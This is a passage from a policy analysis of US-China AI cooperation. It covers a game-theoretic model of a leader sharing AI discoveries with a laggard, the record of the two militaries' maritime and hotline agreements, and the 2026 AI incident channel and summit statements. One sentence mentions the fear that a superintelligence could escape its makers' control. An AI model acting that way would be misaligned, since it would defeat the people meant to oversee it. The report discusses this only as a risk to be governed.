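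In their model, two states build up AI discoveries over a series of periods. The leader starts *G* discoveries ahead, where *G* is at least 1. In each period, each state decides whether to do research, which lowers its payoff by 1. Research may produce a discovery and may also cause an accident that hurts both states. The state with more discoveries can then share some with the other. At some unknown point, a new discovery produces transformative AI, which ends the race and gives a lasting advantage to the state that reaches it first.

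The values below come from one of Stafford and Trager's own examples. They are illustrative, not estimates for the United States and China.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| ν | Chance that a state doing research makes a discovery in a period | 0.4 |
| θ | Chance that a discovery beyond what either state knows produces transformative AI | 0.1 |
| α | Benefit per period of a discovery that one state has alone; if both have it, each gets half | 0.9 |
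| φλ | Expected accident cost to each state, per period, from each state that does research | 0.25 |
| τ | Benefit per period to the state that reaches transformative AI first | 1 |
| κ | Cost per period to the state that loses | 4 |
| δ | Value today of a payoff of 1 next period | 0.95 |

Under the deal, the laggard does no research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard one older discovery, so the gap stays at *G*. The leader does not share the discovery that produces transformative AI. If the leader fails to share, or the laggard does any research, the deal ends and both race.

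Each state compares its expected payoff from the deal with its expected payoff from racing. For a laggard that is *G* discoveries behind, call these *D* and *R*(*G*). The laggard accepts the deal if *D* is at least *R*(*G*).

The leader is tempted to refuse to share just after a discovery, when it can keep everything and start the race *G* + 1 ahead. It shares if its expected payoff from sharing, *S*, is at least its payoff from refusing, *W*(*G* + 1). A wider gap makes racing less attractive to the laggard and more attractive to the leader, so the deal works only if the gap is wide enough for the laggard to accept and narrow enough for the leader to keep sharing.

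With the values above, handing over one discovery lowers the leader's payoff by 0.45 in every later period, a loss of 0.45/(1 − 0.95) = 9 in present value. The rest of the deal is worth 37.2 to the leader, so *S* is 28.2. The same method gives the other payoffs, which exclude the income from discoveries that each state keeps whatever it decides.

| Gap | Laggard: deal | Laggard: race | Leader: share | Leader: refuse and race | Result |
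|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.4 | 1.7 | 28.2 | 24.9 | Laggard refuses |
| 2 | −2.4 | −4.7 | 28.2 | 27.3 | Both accept |
| 3 | −2.4 | −8.2 | 28.2 | 28.7 | Leader refuses |

A deal is possible only when the gap between the leader and the laggard is two, a result Stafford and Trager also found and call the Goldilocks effect. The effect does not occur for all parameter values. If ordinary discoveries are worth little, a laggard that is far enough behind will not race even without a deal. If they are worth too much, no gap allows a deal.

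The leader can be more willing to make the deal when it has more to lose. When the harm from losing, κ, falls from 4 to 1, the leader refuses at every gap because it has less to fear from being overtaken. A leader that fears losing may make concessions to remove the risk if its rival is close enough to be a threat, which partly answers the claim that cooperation must fail if an AI lead is decisive.

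Sharing discoveries with a laggard would sometimes be a better way to keep it out of the race than paying it cash. A leader that paid cash would keep pulling ahead until the laggard could no longer catch up, and the leader could then stop paying. The laggard would foresee this and refuse. Shared discoveries keep the laggard close enough to resume the race, which gives the leader a continuing reason to honor the deal.

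The basic model assumes that each state sees all of the other's research and discoveries. Stafford and Trager also study two versions with less visibility. In one, the laggard can do research secretly, though an accident would expose it. In the other, the laggard can't see what the leader discovers, and the leader shares one discovery on a fixed schedule. Deals remain possible in both versions for some parameter values. But neither version covers the case where both sides' activities are hidden, and Stafford and Trager still think governments will often need to be able to detect cheating on a large scale.

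The right gap would also be hard to find in practice. AI knowledge has no standard unit of measurement, and the two governments may disagree about who is ahead. The Singapore Consensus estimates that open-weight models, which anyone can download, are 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. If the country that is behind can get fairly recent models free, it has less reason to give up research in exchange for older discoveries, although a finished model does not show everything its makers learned.

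The model also relies on the doubtful assumptions that shared discoveries never cause accidents and that the winner can control transformative AI. A technique that works in an American office could fail in a Chinese hospital, and Rendall and colleagues mainly fear that a superintelligence would escape its makers' control. If it did, the laggard would have given up its own research without making either country safe.

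China would also have to let the United States reach transformative AI first. In the example, the laggard expects to lose under the deal and accepts only because it expects to lose more in a race. Many countries accepted a similar position under the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty, agreeing not to build nuclear weapons in return for a promise of help with civilian nuclear technology. But some had a nuclear-armed ally to protect them, and Stafford and Trager acknowledge that major powers would be less willing to take such a risk.

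The nuclear bargain also had a dual-use problem. Stafford and Trager cite research suggesting that countries given civilian nuclear help were more likely to pursue nuclear weapons and eventually get them. One of those studies found that joining the treaty made a country less likely to start a weapons program. The help may have made weapons easier to build, while the treaty's promise of restraint discouraged countries from building them. If so, sharing AI discoveries without such a promise could be worse than not sharing them.

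## What the United States and China have agreed

Washington and Beijing have tried much of what Washington and Moscow did, including rules for encounters at sea, telephone links and, since September 2026, a plan for an AI incident channel, but nothing as ambitious as trading AI discoveries for restraint. The military arrangements are nearly thirty years old, so they offer the closest test of how the Cold War model works between the two rivals.

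### A maritime agreement under another name

The U.S. and Chinese defense departments signed the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement on 19 January 1998. The American delegation kept "incidents at sea" out of the title because the phrase recalled the Cold War, and Washington did not want that sort of relationship with China. Winkler, who advised the delegation, writes for the U.S. Naval Institute that the text still included many provisions of the 1972 U.S.-Soviet agreement. The two sides agreed to meet every year, take turns as host and keep their discussions private.

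The United States and China took more than seventeen years to assemble roughly the detailed rules that the American and Soviet navies had within one year of signing their agreement. In 1994, a regional gathering of navies considered an incidents agreement for the whole western Pacific. It dropped that plan but kept the idea of a shared signalling system, which a working group introduced in 2000. In November 2014, the American and Chinese defense ministers signed a memorandum with rules for encounters between ships, including one against aiming guns or fire-control radar at the other side. Rules for aircraft followed ten months later.

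The new agreement was also easier to interrupt. In August 2022, Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, which Beijing considers part of China. China responded by cancelling the maritime meetings, the talks between regional commanders and the talks on defense policy. The maritime group had last met in December 2021 and did not meet again until April 2024, in Hawaii. By comparison, the reviews under the 1972 agreement continued after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan and the shooting down of a Korean airliner. The United States caused their longest Cold War delay, which lasted six months.

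The maritime meetings have since returned to a regular schedule. Global Times (2026), a Chinese state newspaper, reports that the two sides met in Hawaii on 28 and 29 May 2026 and in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November. In Shanghai they reviewed how well both militaries had followed the encounter rules that year and chose topics for 2027. The article includes no count of incidents, so it doesn't show whether encounters have become safer.

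### Unanswered telephones

The telephone links have a worse record. On 1 April 2001, a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane near the Chinese island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and the damaged American plane made an emergency landing there. The two countries already had the maritime agreement and a leaders' hotline, but American diplomats complained that they couldn't reach Chinese officials by telephone in the first hours.

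The military telephone link of 2008 did not solve the problem. On 4 February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked for a secure call with his Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe, but the Chinese side declined.

According to *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*, a UA.News article that relays a South China Morning Post report, the breakdown came in August 2022, when Beijing "suspended the hotline". The measures Beijing announced that month cancelled meetings but did not mention the telephone link, so officials may simply have stopped answering. Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 to restore military communication, but the two sides then made only limited use of the link, according to the same article.

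A link that fails mainly when relations are bad is much less useful than its average record suggests. If Chinese officials answered in 90% of months, but half of all dangerous incidents happened in the other 10%, the link would be available for only half of the incidents it was meant for.

The US and Chinese militaries' working group on crisis communication and prevention met in Washington on 2 and 3 November 2026. This was the group's fourth meeting, according to Global Times, and its first since the September summit. UA.News calls it the group's first meeting, but later explains that it was the first since 26 September, when China's foreign ministry announced that the two sides would finish a memorandum on the subject. The two defense departments had also held a video meeting of a crisis-communications working group in October 2020, which also suggests that the group had met before.

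The Pentagon reported that the participants discussed additional channels and ways to exchange information quickly, but gave no details of any agreement.

### Why Beijing cuts contact

American officials tend to see Beijing's silence as a tactic. Winkler quotes Admiral Samuel Paparo, who was about to take over the US Indo-Pacific Command, as saying that Chinese crews have orders to be more aggressive. Paparo thinks Beijing wants to create "tense, uncomfortable situations" so that American and allied forces will leave. If he is right, a working telephone line would work against that aim by making those situations less frightening.

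Winkler adds an explanation based on how the Chinese government works. The 1972 agreement was between two governments, with each signatory acting for his country's leader, whereas the agreements with China are between two defense departments. The central government in Beijing apparently does not feel bound by agreements its defense ministry signs, and it has repeatedly told the ministry to break off contact, usually over Taiwan.

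Chinese officials blame Washington for the interruptions. In August 2022, they called Pelosi's visit a violation of Chinese sovereignty. In February 2023, the defense ministry said the United States had used force against a civilian airship and had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation. That June, the Chinese defense minister, Li Shangfu, refused talks with Austin at a conference in Singapore. Li had been under US sanctions since 2018.

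Li also told the conference that these incidents happened near China rather than near other countries, and that the best way to prevent them was for foreign warships and aircraft to stay away. On this view, rules for close encounters mainly make American surveillance safer and give China little in return.

The two governments also disagree about the law on exclusive economic zones. Coastal states may claim these zones out to 200 nautical miles and control fishing and other resources within them. China and several other countries argue that coastal states also have some rights over foreign military activity there, and the United States rejects the claim. Moscow and Washington settled a similar dispute over innocent passage in 1989, but the Soviet navy sailed all over the world and benefited from generous rights of passage. China has had less reason to favor such rights, though this may change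 as its navy travels farther.

The American and Chinese explanations overlap more than either side admits, because in both, Beijing grants or withholds contact depending on how Washington behaves. Contact resumed after November 2023 although Washington had announced no change to its patrols, which suggests that the break was partly a temporary protest. The limited use of the telephone afterwards fits Paparo's explanation better.

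The United States has also cut back contact in protest, though for shorter periods than China. The US Navy shortened the 1980 review to show its displeasure over Afghanistan, and Weinberger postponed the 1985 review after Major Nicholson's death.

Publicity makes honest discussion harder. A Soviet admiral could admit a pilot's mistake at a private meeting, but commanders today often learn of an alleged violation from a video on social media. Winkler doubts that a Chinese admiral would admit to bad flying once such a video is public.

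### The Geneva talks and the Lima statement

In November 2023, when Biden and Xi met near San Francisco, the two governments agreed to hold official talks on AI. Their delegations met in Geneva in May 2024. *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) calls these talks the first official dialogue on AI between the two countries and describes the results as modest.

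Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls the Geneva meeting a mismatch. Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department led a team of American technical experts, while China sent political and foreign policy officials. An American who wanted to discuss how a model fails therefore had no obvious counterpart. Under the 1972 agreement, a naval officer could complain to another naval officer who understood what a dangerous turn looked like.

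The two sides' choice of delegates reflected different aims. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* suggests that Beijing saw the talks partly as a way to steady the whole relationship, as earlier climate talks had been. Washington wanted a specialized discussion of risk and national security. Both aims are reasonable, but a delegation seeking steadier relations can count the meeting itself as a success, while one seeking a specialized discussion needs a result on AI.

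The most definite result came in Lima, Peru, in November 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their written accounts of the meeting. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, written before the new dialogue began, calls it the only concrete understanding on AI that the two countries had reached.

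The statement did not define human control or provide a way to check compliance. A president who approved a launch after an AI system had picked the targets and recommended the timing would presumably comply with it. Even so, the two countries made a shared public commitment about the most dangerous possible use of AI without having to give up any weapons.

Asia Society reports that the Geneva talks ended when the American administration changed in January 2025, mainly because of how Washington had staffed them. The naval reviews, by contrast, continued under four presidents, from Nixon to Reagan. Under a standing agreement, each new administration inherited a scheduled meeting that it would have had to cancel, whereas no further Geneva talks had been scheduled.

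Zhu (2026) reports in *Sino-US cooperation on AI on the table* that Trump and Xi agreed to resume an official AI dialogue when they met in Beijing in May 2026. The two governments had by then gone two years without one. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026), deputy director of a security research center at Tsinghua University in Beijing, finds the gap remarkable given how fast AI had developed and how many incidents it had caused. She argues for practical cooperation alongside competition.

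### Two texts from September 2026

The AI incident channel came out of Xi's state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September 2026. Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel* reports that economic officials discussed early warnings of AI threats when they met in New York before the summit. According to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent concentrated on creating the channel. Because the idea came up in economic talks, the channel could benefit from trade negotiators' regular meetings, but either side might also be tempted to use it as a bargaining chip.

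The two governments published separate statements, not a joint agreement. The White House released a fact sheet late on 25 September, and China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) the next day. The ministry listed AI seventh. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the AI passages from both texts, which are nearly the same length.

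| Subject | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status of the talks | The two countries "established" them | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of them |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Topics | Risks and benefits of SI | Risks and benefits of AI |
| Incident channel | The countries agreed to establish one for "SI incidents" | The countries agree to establish one for "AI incidents" |

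"Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general. The White House said the two sides had agreed to use it, but the Chinese text does not use the term. China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*.

Researchers normally reserve "superintelligence" for systems that far surpass people, so a badly programmed drone could cause an AI incident but not a superintelligence incident. The White House almost certainly did not mean to exclude such incidents, but a government could use the ambiguity to avoid reporting an accident. Defining the term in one sentence would remove the ambiguity.

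The governments still had to build the channel promised in both texts, and neither text defines an incident. As Berkowitz points out, it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel or what the two sides would tell each other.

The two governments also use the talks for somewhat different political ends. Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called them an important pathway for the global governance of AI and said the United Nations should have a central role, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. Bessent focused on narrower dangers, such as AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to terrorists or other private groups. An incident channel can serve both purposes, but Trump has rejected global regulation of AI, so he will do little to help China achieve its broader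 goal.

According to the Chinese text, the two militaries will also conclude their memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". This would be another agreement between defense departments, so it would have the weakness Winkler sees in the 1998 agreement. The presidents back the AI incident channel, so it should be harder for a single ministry to ignore. But nobody has published a signed document, and a president can drop an unsigned promise quite easily.

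Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, was more hopeful. He told the Associated Press that the emphasis on working-level contacts and crisis management suggested an effort to make stability depend less on the two leaders' personal relationship, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

### Bessent's speech of 10 November

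Bessent described a larger agenda in a speech in New York nine days before the next summit. He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, The Straits Times reports. He also said they had agreed to set up a direct channel to alert each other to serious incidents.

His word "serious" would be a sensible limit, but it does not appear in either September text. The plan to discuss testing goes well beyond an alert system and touches on evaluations, which Bucknall and colleagues rated as riskier to share than protocols. The risk would depend largely on whether the officials compared general procedures or the tests themselves, which Bessent did not specify.

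Outside experts had lower expectations. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told VOA that the most realistic goal was a conversation about how each country sees the risks and what it can do about them at home. Chris McGuire thought the September results might already be close to the most that relations between the two countries would allow.

### The Shenzhen meeting

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, during a summit of Pacific economies. Public accounts of what they agreed about AI differ a good deal.

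| Account | What it contains about AI |
|---|---|
| Chinese written account, 19 November | Xi said the two countries should communicate more to guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control |
| Trump, 19 November | Both leaders thought some minimal safeguards would be good, but they did not discuss definitions |
| Bessent, 20 November | Both leaders agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions made with AI |
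| Trump, 20 November | The two countries will set up "joint guardrails" |

The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), presents human control as Xi's proposal rather than an agreement between the two men. It does not mention military decisions or the AI incident channel. The day after the meeting, CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* noted that the White House had not yet published an account.

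VOA found no mention of the understanding on military decisions in any written statement from the talks, so the evidence for it is Bessent's television interview. This makes it weaker than the Lima statement, which covered only nuclear weapons but which both governments put in writing.

Bessent also described the understanding in two ways. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he first says that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and then that nobody should launch a "major military operation" without human involvement. A drone that fires on a patrol boat without human involvement would violate the first version but might not violate the second, because one shot is hardly a major operation, even though it could lead to one.

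TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor compliance. The two governments would have to decide how much human involvement is enough, for example whether an officer must approve each shot or can approve a whole day's operation in the morning.

Kitsch Liao told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure may come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless someone has defined which decisions people must make. He also thinks there are still too few concrete scenarios showing how an AI error could start or prolong a war. American and Chinese officers could work on such scenarios together without showing each other any software.

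Trump's promise of "joint guardrails" was new, since he had long argued that regulation would help China. But KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he did not say what they would be, when the governments would negotiate them or how they would apply. The previous day, according to iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*, he had said that he and Xi had not discussed what minimal safeguards would mean. They therefore seem unlikely to have settled much about the guardrails.

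Xi and Trump also met President Putin in Shenzhen. The three leaders declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and agreed to discuss ways to reduce nuclear risks, according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). The same article argues that three-way negotiations would be neither fair nor realistic for now, because China's arsenal is so much smaller than those of the United States and Russia. As in the Cold War, though, a government can discuss how to avoid starting a war by mistake without accepting a cap on its weapons.

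### Chip restrictions three days before the summit

On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on advanced AI chips. Earlier controls had focused on chip sales to China. The new rules were meant to stop Chinese companies from renting the same computing power in data centers abroad. China's foreign and commerce ministries both objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The Straits Times reports that the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures and that Bessent's own department had helped draft the restrictions.

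Bessent was negotiating with China about AI safety while helping to keep AI hardware out of Chinese hands. He saw no contradiction, telling CNBC that competition had nothing to do with an agreement to keep humans involved in major operations, and that an American lead was the best defense against dangerous Chinese models. Cui Fan, an economist at a university in Beijing, thinks Washington wants to manage the risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage. The United States had similar aims with the Soviet Union in 1972.

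Beijing's reaction is some evidence that this can work. China did not cancel the summit, and the maritime meeting in Shanghai opened two days after the new rules came out. In August 2022, it had cut off the same maritime meetings within days of Pelosi's visit to Taiwan. Beijing may now value the military contacts more, but it may also consider chips less serious than Taiwan, and it had a summit to host that week. A new crisis over Taiwan would be a much better test, and the AI incident channel has not been through one.

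### The AI incident channel beside the hotline and the 1971 agreement

The channel's public terms are thinner than those of either Cold War arrangement.

| | Hotline, 1963 | Accidents Measures Agreement, 1971 | AI incident channel, as of late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | An emergency, without a definition | Certain nuclear incidents, warning signals and missile launches | An AI or "SI" incident, without a definition |
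| Operators | Communications staff in each capital, on behalf of the leaders | Mainly the hotline; from 1988, permanent centers for launch notices | No office announced |
| Deadline | Prompt delivery to the leader once a message arrives | Immediate notice of incidents; advance notice of some launches | None announced |
| Duties | Keep the link working and deliver messages | Notify the other side, and try to disarm or destroy a stray weapon | Set up the channel; no published duty to report anything |

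Like the hotline, the channel does not specify which events should trigger its use. That was good enough in 1963 because the leaders could recognize a crisis and decide when to write. A company engineer or a junior official may be the first to notice an AI incident, and would need to know whether to report it. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution distinguishes accidents and unexpected behavior during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. The 1971 agreement focused on accidental, unauthorized and unexplained events. A government would be unlikely to report its own deliberate attack, but the two governments might want to share information about an attack by a terrorist group, much as Semenov wanted to do about a nuclear provocation.

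Who should operate the channel depends on the type of incident. Paul Triolo suggests technical staff, who would be better than diplomats at explaining how an AI agent had got into a network. But Sisson told VOA that an incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both leaders. This suggests separate channels for staff and leaders, as the United States and the Soviet Union had after the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers opened in 1988. If China assigned the job to its foreign ministry and the United States assigned it to engineers, the mismatch at Geneva would recur during an incident, when it would do more harm.

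The missing deadline matters less than it seems while neither side has a duty to report. Bessent spoke of the two sides "alerting each other", which describes what he expects but does not oblige either side to do it. If a Chinese AI agent damaged an American hospital's computers and Beijing said nothing, Beijing would not have broken any published term. The hotline also came without a duty to report, and the 1971 agreement added duties to report certain nuclear dangers eight years later.

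Triolo thinks the channel could remain useful when tension rises if the two sides protect the sensitive information they send over it. The maritime and telephone links suggest that its usefulness would depend, more basically, on whether Chinese officials answer. Regular test messages, like those on the Moscow link, would check the equipment and get officials on both sides used to replying, but they would not prove that anyone would reply during a crisis.

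By 28 November 2026, 64 days after the White House announcement, neither government had publicly reported that the AI incident channel was working. The delay was not yet unusual, since the Moscow hotline opened 71 days after Washington and Moscow signed the memorandum creating it. But the 1963 memorandum specified the circuits and equipment, while the September texts have only one sentence each on the AI channel. A closer comparison may be the American paper of December 1962, which suggested a link and led to a signed memorandum six months later. Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December 2026.
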